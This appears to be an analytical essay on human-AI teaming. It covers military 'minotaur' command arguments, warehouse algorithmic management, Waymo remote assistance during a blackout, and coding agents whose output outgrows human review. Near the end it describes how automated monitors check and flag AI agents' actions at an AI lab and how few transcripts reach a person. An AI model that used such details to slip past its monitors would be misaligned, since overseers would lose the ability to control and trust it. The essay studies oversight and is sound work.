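Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, begin by observing that AI is better at mental work than robots are at physical work. Computers learned to calculate and play chess long before they could reliably recognise a cup and pick it up. They think the success of drones has hidden this difference, because aircraft meet few obstacles and don't have to handle anything. People still have to haul guns through mud and clear buildings on land, and load weapons and repair engines at sea. Software can combine video, satellite images and intercepted signals to find targets faster than a person could. In strategy games, where programs and people have identical units, War on the Rocks credits the programs' success to better command and control. If machines can do the mental work but people have to do the physical work, it makes sense to put the machine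 in charge, as many warehouses already do.

Speed strengthens the argument that machines will lead. If one army's soldiers position and load a gun while software chooses the targets and aims, a rival army that waits for an officer to choose will fire later and may not survive to fire again. Sparrow and Henschke therefore expect minotaurs to beat centaurs, and in an interview about the article Sparrow warned of an arms race.

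A machine could take command without anyone announcing it. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and it has asked companies for software to detect targets and help plan missions. If the headset marked a figure in a window as a threat, the soldier would know that it is usually right, that it can draw on cameras all over the battlefield, and that ignoring the warning could get the rest of the squad killed. Sparrow and Henschke argue that such advice acquires the force of an order over time.

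They give two reasons for this deference, which call for different remedies. One is automation bias, which training might reduce. The other is that the software may really be better informed than the soldier, which becomes more likely as the software improves. A well-trained soldier would then obey it more often. They suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model example of a centaur, is already a minotaur because its operators are unlikely to overrule it.

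The last step in the argument is that commanders have a moral duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk. If software can prevent friendly fire and find enemy weapons before they shoot, then keeping a slower human in charge leads to avoidable deaths among soldiers, and commanders may have a duty to let the software direct the troops. The extreme case would be an AI general, which Sparrow and Henschke consider infeasible for now because military simulations don't represent terrain, people and weapons accurately enough for software to learn from them.

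### Where the team ends

Sparrow and Henschke concede that their contrast is overdrawn and that the answer depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad that takes its orders from software is a minotaur, but the company it belongs to may still be a centaur if a human captain commands the software. Even an AI general would presumably get its war aims from civilian leaders.

"Who leads?" therefore has several correct answers. If the boundary is wide enough, every army with a human politician at the top is a centaur, and if it is narrow enough, a soldier glancing at a headset is a minotaur. In *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, a framework for people who run organisations, Jadad (2026) deals with this by applying the labels to one decision or task at a time. He places centaurs and minotaurs on a scale from purely human to purely AI, with equal partnership in the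 middle, and notes that a single decision can move gradually along it while job titles stay the same. His test for a minotaur is "whether human presence still has force or has become ceremony".

Sparrow and Henschke also stretch the idea less helpfully, suggesting that many autonomous weapons are the heads of minotaurs whose bodies are the people who load and repair them. But a mechanic who refuels a drone doesn't take orders from it. Jadad, citing their article, describes the minotaur as a shift of both control and operational centrality towards the machine, but in the military cases one often shifted without the other.

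### Scharre's reply

In the 2023 discussion, Scharre called the minotaur a "really compelling image" and admitted that recent progress in AI had surprised him. He answered that people still choose how to use the technology. For some tasks only performance matters, and if a machine drives more safely than a person, it should probably drive. Other tasks may belong to people even if machines could do them better. He considers decisions about the use of force "the essence of the military profession". He cited the very different uses of facial recognition in China and the United States as evidence that such choices are real.

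He also doubted that armed forces would rush to adopt AI. It then accounted for about 1 percent of the US defense budget, although a former defense secretary had called it his top priority. Officers can be attached to the work that defines them, as cavalrymen were when the tank arrived. Generals might also be much less drawn than chess players to a program that wins with moves nobody understands.

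In 2015 Scharre predicted that human-led teams would fight best, which gave every army a selfish reason to keep people in charge. By 2023 he was arguing instead that people should stay in charge of certain decisions, perhaps even at some military disadvantage. Sparrow objected that a country losing battles to an enemy with AI commanders would find that disadvantage very hard to accept. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar dilemma for the Pentagon, which would have to let AI act without oversight or give up an advantage to less scrupulous rivals if teams of people and machines perform poorly.

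Sparrow expected armies to adopt threat assessment and targeting software quickly because it saves their own soldiers. The targeting doctrine of April 2026, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, fits his forecast better than Scharre's picture of slow-moving institutions. Scharre has also told 80,000 Hours that, over several decades, war might become too fast for people to manage. Both men still want limits, and Sparrow's firmest is that nobody should start a war because a machine has chosen the moment.

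### Handlers instead of users

Centaurs and minotaurs are both called teams, but some critics think "team" is the wrong word. Teammates share a goal, can explain themselves and answer for what they do, and a missile battery does none of these things. Calling it a teammate could encourage its crew to trust it as they would a colleague, and make it easier to blame the machine when something goes wrong.

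Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, cites such criticism but keeps the word "team" and wants to replace "user" instead. A person using a hammer expects it to do what the hand directs, whereas advanced AI can behave in ways that even its makers can't explain. He also finds the centaur metaphor misleading, because picturing the human and machine as one body hides the possibility that the machine will act against the person's intentions. He proposes that people act as *handlers*, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. *War Elephants* (2024) had already made a similar comparison to the mahout, who directs an elephant through commands and long acquaintance.

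A dog handler doesn't need to understand the animal's brain. The handler has worked with the dog throughout its training, knows what confuses it, decides when to let it off the leash and is responsible for what it does next. Wood would likewise have the handlers of military AI attend its training and try to trick it to learn how it fails. In the field, they would have to refuse to use it when the risk to civilians was too high. After a mission, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

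Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can appear in every drone at once. Software doesn't panic, but bad training data or enemy interference can cause it to make errors. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending one. He suggests that handlers get to know a program that technicians can move between machines, so that they can sacrifice a machine and keep the program.

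Patriot crews in 2003, who had seldom seen their system make mistakes, would have benefited from this kind of training. The proposal suits targeting software less well. An officer reviewing names from Lavender saw only its output, one name at a time, and had no chance to see its mistakes. Familiarity can also become outdated, because an update can change a program's behaviour overnight, which does not happen with a dog.

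Wood argues that naming the handler makes it clear who answers for a bad outcome. That is fair only if the handler had the time and information to say no. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and no direct link to headquarters, so giving its members a new title would only have made them easier to blame.

### Would machine command be wrong?

Sparrow and Henschke take the moral objections to their prediction seriously. One worry is that a machine would waste lives, for instance by using soldiers to clear a path for a more powerful robot. They distinguish wasting lives, which better software might prevent, from risking them at all. Some people would object to a machine sending anyone to die, even if it sent fewer people to their deaths than any general would.

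One version of this objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. A human commander can at least recognise that a soldier has a will and a life of his own, but it is hard to see how a machine could show that respect.

Another version comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if that person treats them kindly. Power is less arbitrary when its holder must give reasons to the people affected. Software can produce sentences that look like reasons, but Sparrow argues that it has no "skin in the game" and doesn't stand behind its words as an officer does.

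One reply is that human command is open to the same complaints. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors may send them to their deaths without explaining why. Sparrow and Henschke accept that this makes the ethics of machine command look much like the ethics of command in general.

The reply is stronger against the Kantian objection than against the republican one. Armies limit an officer's power. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and an officer who gives one can go to prison. A machine has no liberty to lose, so the limits would have to apply to a human who answered for its orders and understood them well enough to justify them. Someone who enlisted to serve under officers also hasn't clearly consented to serve under software, and Sparrow doubts that many people would sign up to be "fodder for the machines".

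Another case concerns parents who learn that a machine sent their child into a fatal battle and want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. But that commander might not be to blame if they had good reason to trust the software and could not have foreseen its decision.

The remaining objection is the feeling that putting machines in command of people ranks machines above people. Sparrow and Henschke point out that anyone who relies on this feeling should also worry about autonomous weapons. If a machine may not order a soldier into danger, it is hard to explain why it may choose an enemy to kill. An army could answer that it owes more to its own soldiers than to the enemy's, but that answer appeals to loyalty, while the objection was about the value of human life.

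Refusing machine command would be hard in practice. Countries could build better robots to do the physical work instead of people, but software that can navigate a forest might also be better at planning a campaign. They could negotiate a ban on minotaur teams, though each would still need a plan for an enemy that ignored it.

### The five cases side by side

The table describes Patriot in automatic mode and the plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), which have not yet fought.

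| | Apache and drone | Patriot | Fighter and CCAs | Drones in Ukraine | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | Crew and ground commander | Commanders, through rules and firing mode | Pilot, through general orders | Commanders and drone crews | Commanders, who also set the threshold for the list |
| Who selects the target | Crew | Computer, unless the crew objects | Pilot or another operator | People, almost always | Software proposes, an officer approves |
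| Who or what carries out the attack | Crew | Battery | Drone's software, within set limits | Pilot, sometimes with software for the last stretch | Aircraft and artillery crews |
| Who can stop it in time | Gunner, even after launch | Crew, if it has a reason to doubt the computer | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works | Officer, in as little as 20 seconds per target |
| What the operation cannot lose | Helicopter | Radar and computer | Crewed fighter, for now | Drones, their pilots and the infantry | Software, once the staff has shrunk |
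| Whose limits set the pace | Mostly the helicopter's | Battery's | Pilot's | Drones' | Human reviewers' |

The row on stopping an attack separates the cases better than the row on goals. People set the goals in all five cases, so all five are centaurs by that standard. Their ability to intervene varies, from a gunner who can move the laser spot while the missile is flying to an officer who has 20 seconds and nothing to check a name against.

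**Machines think better than they move.** Evidence from Ukraine supports the part of this claim about movement. Ground robots get stuck where soldiers can climb or wade, and only infantry can hold a village. But the division of labour there is the reverse of a minotaur's. Machines fly into targets and haul supplies, while people do most of the thinking and control the machines remotely. Sparrow and Henschke give this arrangement too little weight because they compare AI with robots that operate on their own. Ground robots already carry many of Ukraine's frontline supplies, work that Sparrow and Henschke expected to remain with people. Heavy jamming could still prove them right, since it cuts the link between operator and robot.

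The cases give less support to the half of the argument about thinking. Patriot's computer mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, Maven was worse than people at recognising tanks, and pixel lock steers worse than a pilot with a clear picture. Newer software may do better, but these failures still fit the brittleness that Scharre described, and they are a good reason to want a person who can check the machine.

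**Speed favours machine decisions.** Missile defence supports this, because a crew can't manage every step of intercepting a ballistic missile. But speed there led to a weapon that fires by itself. When events move too fast for people to decide, they usually also move too fast for people to carry out a machine's orders. A minotaur has the advantage only where people can do their part beforehand, such as loading the launchers. Much of the war in Ukraine is slow, and preparing an assault can take days. The 20-second reviews of Lavender's list were rushed because of a demand for more targets. The speed of events didn't require them, since most of the men on the list were not about to attack anyone.

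**Advice that is usually right becomes an order.** The cases support this claim best. The Patriot crew in Kuwait and the officers who approved Lavender's names had the authority to refuse but little basis for doing so. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, goes further, arguing that on-the-loop supervision systematically turns into rubber-stamping in realistic conditions. That is too sweeping. Ukrainian pilots decline to use pixel lock whenever they can keep their video, and they can do so because they see the target for themselves. In the Patriot and Lavender cases, the advice had the force of an order partly because people with rank backed it. Army training encouraged Patriot crews to defer to the machine and, by the Israeli officers' account, their superiors encouraged them to defer to Lavender.

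**Protecting troops requires machine direction.** The cases count most heavily against this claim. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot system killed three friendly airmen. A human order to hold fire ended the danger to pilots, though it left soldiers on the ground exposed to missiles. Ukraine protects its infantry mainly by sending robots in their place, with people at the controls. The claim could still become true if software becomes better than people at telling friend from foe. People make this mistake too, as when an F-16 pilot attacked a friendly battery in the 2003 campaign. But the software would have to demonstrate its advantage in cluttered skies with faulty transponders, where Patriot failed.

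The verdict on several of these episodes depends on who counts as part of the team. A Patriot battery in automatic mode looks like a minotaur, but the Air Force commanders who stopped it from firing in April 2003 were plainly in charge of it. An officer reviewing Lavender's list was closer to carrying out the machine's decisions than to directing it, but the superiors who set the threshold could have halved the list in an afternoon by changing it.

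No case contains a machine that openly commands soldiers in battle. In the closest case, a command post guides a Russian infantryman by radio through gaps that a drone has found. An officer watching the drone's video makes the decisions, and the infantryman carries them out. If software could interpret the video well enough, it could replace the officer, and the infantryman might not notice any difference in his orders.

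## Warehouse workers and remote helpers of driverless taxis

Sparrow and Henschke cite large warehouses as workplaces where software already gives people orders of this kind. A warehouse worker may control little beyond their own hand movements. With driverless taxis, by contrast, the car drives and a person in an office advises it when its software is unsure.

### One item in twelve seconds

In older warehouses, pickers walk the aisles following directions on a handheld scanner. In robotic ones, including many of Amazon's, pickers stand at a station and robots bring the shelves to them.

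1. Software chooses a shelf that holds the item and sends a robot to fetch it.
2. A screen shows the item, and a light marks its compartment.
3. The picker takes the item out and scans it. The system rejects a wrong item.
4. The picker puts it in the container that another light indicates, and the next item appears on the screen.

If a warehouse worker picks 300 items an hour, each pick takes 12 seconds. Software decides what the worker picks next and when the next shelf arrives. The worker can choose how to stand and reach, and can report a missing or damaged item.

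Warehouses use the same scans to score workers, typically on items per hour and the length of any gaps between scans. France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023 over measures like these. One flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more. Amazon disputed the findings and said such systems were standard in the industry.

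### Output, discretion and injuries

The best experiments on output and discretion come from warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided pickers into two groups for 15 days. One group collected its tasks from a machine and the other from a human distributor. Pickers who used the machine considered the process fairer and worked about 16 to 18 percent faster. The study attributes the gain to this sense of fairness, which is plausible, since a human distributor might favour friends. The study doesn't show that people like having software set their pace.

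Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied workers who packed orders into boxes chosen by software (*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, 2022). The workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, sometimes because they had information the software lacked and sometimes because its plan was too awkward to carry out. The researchers then used the workers' decisions to train a program that predicted when they would switch to a larger box and suggested that box in advance, which left them less to decide. In a randomised trial, this reduced switching from 29.5 to 23.8 percent of the targeted packages and cut their packing time by 4.5 percent.

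In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. This makes sense if robots remove some of the walking and heavy lifting but leave people repeating the same movements faster. Because Amazon chose which warehouses to automate, the comparison provides weaker evidence than the Alibaba experiments.

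In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. The report also described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. It said its injury rate had fallen since 2019 and that Soteria's analysis was unsound. The committee's comparison can't separate the effect of software from the effects of Amazon's size or the goods it handles. Soteria's finding is harder to dismiss because the study was Amazon's own, though the company's objection to it would be easier to judge if it published the data.

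### Rules that put a person back

California's warehouse quota law took effect in 2022. It requires large employers to describe each quota to workers in writing, and bars them from enforcing a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Several other states have passed similar laws. These laws don't directly cap the speed of work, but they give workers grounds to challenge a quota.

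The state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the law in 2024. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged people over a long period against the performance of their whole site. This defence points to a general weakness in quota laws. If a worker's score depends on colleagues' speed, the slowest workers will still be at risk even if everyone works faster, although no manager has set a quota.

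In 2019 The Verge published documents in which Amazon's lawyers described a system that automatically generated warnings and terminations for low productivity. Amazon said supervisors could override the system and denied that a machine dismissed anyone. A California law of September 2026 bars employers from dismissing workers based on an AI's decision alone. Its value will depend on how well the person in charge can examine the case. A manager who sees only the score and has a minute to approve it is in much the same position as the officers who approved names from Lavender.

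The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive generally leaves out warehouse employees with ordinary contracts, although software may direct them more closely than it directs delivery riders.

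### The worker the warehouse can't yet replace

The warehouse comes closer to a minotaur than any of the military cases, but people are still central to it. By the loss test, both the software and the pickers are necessary. Amazon's software scatters stock across the shelves, so people could hardly find anything without it. Without pickers, most of the goods would stay on the shelves. Pickers therefore have power as a group, but not individually, because the software can send the next shelf to someone else.

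Under the limits test, workers' hands and backs limit the pace, and the software pushes workers towards that limit. Workers also produce much of the output, since they do most of the picking. So they lack control because of how the company has divided the work, not because they are unimportant to the operation. A law or a union could change that division without changing the robots.

### What a remote helper can do

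Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, when one of its cars meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, the car sends a request to a pool of remote staff. An available person with the right training looks at the request and might answer a question or suggest a path round the obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and the staff member returns to the pool, usually within seconds.

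Remote staff can't steer, brake or accelerate, with one limited exception at Waymo. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never used this outside training. A senior team in the United States also deals with collisions, police and towing.

Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks receive only advice from remote staff and will pull safely off the road if nobody answers.

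This arrangement, in which the person proposes an action and the computer can reject it, does not fit well on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Waymo presents the computer's ability to reject advice as a safeguard, and it probably does protect against advice that would send a car into a cyclist. It is less useful when the software requested help because it could not assess the situation.

That happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US safety board, the NTSB, reports that a stopped Waymo car sent a staff member in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The staff member answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Markey's office asked whether the staff member had a US driving licence, a question better suited to Waymo's staff in the Philippines than to someone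 in Michigan. The more general problem is that the car's software acted on a human's mistake, much as people act on mistakes made by computers.

### One person for every 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Because nobody watches a particular car, the ratio measures staffing, not how many cars a person supervises.

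Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. Waymo's other figures allow a rough estimate. It provides 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours in that time, or one hour for every 34 rides. If each ride produced one request, staff would have about 106 seconds to deal with it. Waymo says that answers take seconds and that its software resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone replies. On an ordinary day, 70 people therefore appear to be more than enough.

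### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software sometimes also requested confirmation from remote staff, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was much smaller.

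According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waited at intersections until somebody replied, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and tried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

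Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Over the same day, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The software could therefore usually handle a dark signal, and many of the cars that blocked a junction may only have been waiting for permission.

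Early reports, such as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), suggested instead that the cars might have lost contact with remote staff because the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Some probably did, but Waymo's account explains the timing better, because the serious trouble started hours after the first signals failed, when requests surged. The company also had little reason to invent a backlog that made its staffing look inadequate. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

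### Why the ratio stopped working

A staffing level can be ample one minute and far too low the next, even if the number of cars per helper stays the same. Suppose 25 staff are free to help 400 cars, or one person for every 16 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, together they can give 50 answers a minute. If the traffic signals go dark and each car reaches one every three minutes, the cars will send about 133 requests a minute.

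| Share of dark signals at which a car requests help | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Average wait before staff reach a request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 | Almost none |
| 30 percent | 38 | Almost none |
| 50 percent | 62 | 1.5 minutes |
| 100 percent | 114 | 4.5 minutes |

If the staff can give 50 answers a minute to 400 cars, each car can get one every eight minutes. If every car needs an answer at every signal, each drives for three minutes, waits for four and a half and spends half a minute on the answer. Raising the share of signals at which cars need an answer from 10 to 30 percent makes almost no difference to the waits. They begin at 40 percent, when the staff have no spare time left, so a manager who had seen the system run smoothly all afternoon would have little warning.

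These numbers are invented, and the example is more optimistic than the real situation. Waymo's staff also had cars in other cities to help. A waiting car can hold up the cars behind it, including other Waymos. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that staff might need to free some cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. The fan-out formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that requests are well spaced.

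The cars' behaviour while waiting made the shortage worse. Waymo told Markey that a car would look for a safe place to pull over if it couldn't maintain a stable connection. A car with a working connection may still have to wait in a queue for an answer, and on 20 December some cars in this situation stayed at the intersection. Anyone designing a machine that depends on occasional help should decide what it does when help is available but late.

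### The other queue

People who needed to move a stopped car also had to wait. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written for the city's emergency services as well as its transport agency, describes 31 calls that dispatchers made to Waymo's first-responder hotline. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before.

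These reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the road. Waymo retrieved 62 by hand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company knew of two that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four.

The city admits that it can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records, and it thinks they miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The backlog also didn't cause every problem, since firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the burning electrical substation at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before requests surged. But the hotline delays are well documented, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed them on the same surge, so the company's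 two main channels for human help failed at the same time.

### More staff, or fewer questions

Keeping up with the last row of the example would take 57 staff instead of 25, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo's main changes do this. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross at dark traffic signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns managers of a sudden rise in requests so they can act sooner.

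This is sensible, because the check was causing more trouble than it prevented. It also moves a decision from a person to the car, for the same reason that overloaded fighter pilots may leave more decisions to their drones. The Austin school bus case shows that the human check wasn't always reliable. But the evidence that cars can manage without it comes mainly from traffic signals that had lost power, and an earthquake would also block roads and damage buildings. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

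Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it could add remote staff as demand required and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. Since July, a state law has required driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. San Francisco wants further requirements, including emergency plans that the companies test with the city and update as their fleets grow. After traffic broke down again on 4 July, the mayor wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reports.

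The fleet is growing quickly. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that it had reached roughly 4,000 cars in October. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 remote staff on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car because software improvements keep reducing requests per mile. Having fewer staff per car would save money on ordinary days but leave fewer people to share the work when thousands of cars had the same problem at once.

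### Small in number, hard to lose

The cars are central by the output test, because they drive more than four million miles a week and remote staff drive none of those miles. They are usually central by the limits test too, because the plan has to fit where they can operate and when they need to charge. During the power cut, however, the limit was how quickly 70 people could answer questions.

The result of the loss test also depends on how many cars need help at the time. If the remote staff left on a quiet afternoon, most cars could keep driving for a while, though the few that needed advice would begin to collect at the roadside or in the road. On 20 December, even with its remote staff in place, Waymo suspended service within an hour of the surge because they couldn't keep up.

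Several parties share control of a driverless taxi. Passengers choose the destination, the car's software determines each manoeuvre and the company decides whether the service runs. Remote staff influence a small number of choices and can't take over if the software doesn't act on their input. The ambulance crew on Natoma Street had the most urgent reason to move a car that evening, but had to wait for the company to answer.

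## Software agents, their human reviewers, and what carries over from the military

AI agents that write software sometimes ask people for help partway through a job, as driverless cars do during a trip, but the people responsible for them mostly assign the work and later decide whether to accept the result. At some companies these agents now write most of the code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Guidance on Code.mil, a Defense Department website, describes generative AI as turning developers from creators into reviewers, and elsewhere the site calls this kind of work human-machine teaming.

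### One change, from request to release

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to build a feature that lets customers change the delivery address after they have paid. The table shows how the code change moves through a typical team. Companies differ most in whether they require the human review.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer describes the feature and what counts as finished | Engineer |
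| Plan | The agent reads the existing code and proposes which parts to change | Agent, unless the engineer objects |
| Write and test | The agent writes the code, runs tests and fixes whatever fails | Agent |
| Submit | The change becomes a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the team's shared code | Engineer, or the agent if the engineer allows it |
| Automated review | A second AI program looks for bugs, and the agent corrects them | The two programs |
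| Human review | A colleague reads the change, then approves it or sends it back | Colleague |
| Merge | The change joins the shared code | Engineer, or software once the change has the required approvals |
| Release | Software sends the new version to a few customers, then to everyone, and withdraws it if errors rise | Software, within limits that engineers set |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent writes code at level 7 but merges it at level 5, because a colleague has to approve the merge. If the team lets software approve merges instead, merging also moves to level 7, even though the agent is the same.

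Some engineers have stopped giving agents step-by-step instructions. Buntz (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying his job is now "to write loops". A loop keeps an agent working until it meets a condition the engineer has defined. This is supervisory control much as the undersea engineers described it in 1978, with a mechanical arm that kept turning a nut until it came free.

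A loop is only as good as its stopping condition. In the shop example, the condition might be that all the tests pass. If the agent overlooks that sending a parcel abroad costs more, and also writes the tests, they will contain the same oversight and pass. The AI reviewer may find nothing wrong either, since the code matches the tests. A colleague who knows how the shop charges for postage would probably notice, but only if they read as far as the postage code.

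### Twice the output, about the same amount of reviewing

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

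AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. The gain grew with use, so the average over the whole period was lower, at about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method. The gains were concentrated in newer code. The company encouraged AI use and didn't limit spending, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

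The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. But the company reviewed the work very differently.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
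| Share that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Rough estimates from multiplying the rows of the table show that human reviewers commented on about eight of each developer's pull requests a month before the increase and about nine afterwards, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about two to fourteen. People seem to have done roughly as much careful reviewing as before, while most of the additional code got no human review. Comments are an imperfect sign of care, though, because a reviewer may read every line and have nothing to add.

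Human review also remained slow for the changes that still received it. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took 63 hours or more from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up its work overall by sending fewer changes through human review.

The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching little that tests and AI programs would miss. Or the damage may appear later, as service failures or code that is hard to maintain, which these measures leave out. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out a slow decline.

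### Agents that do AI research

AI companies use agents for research as well as for ordinary software. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

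According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. "Led" therefore refers only to how much of the work Claude does, and a person still sets the task and can reject the result.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might, for example, take an engineer's message that "Claude built this" at face value. The records are still probably better evidence than Anthropic had offered before. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, criticised the staff survey in an earlier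 Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The increase since February is so large that some of it is very likely real, but the 26 percent figure needs an outside check. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

The same publication shows how little of the agents' activity people see. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 out of a billion. After the agents have acted, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other software reviews these, and about 50 reach a person.

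Spending an hour on each of the 50 would take little more than one full-time job, so a staff shortage is unlikely to explain why the number is so low. The automated review may simply be good at dismissing false alarms. Reading a random sample of the other 99,950 transcripts would help show whether it is.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own agents. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it wants to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions.

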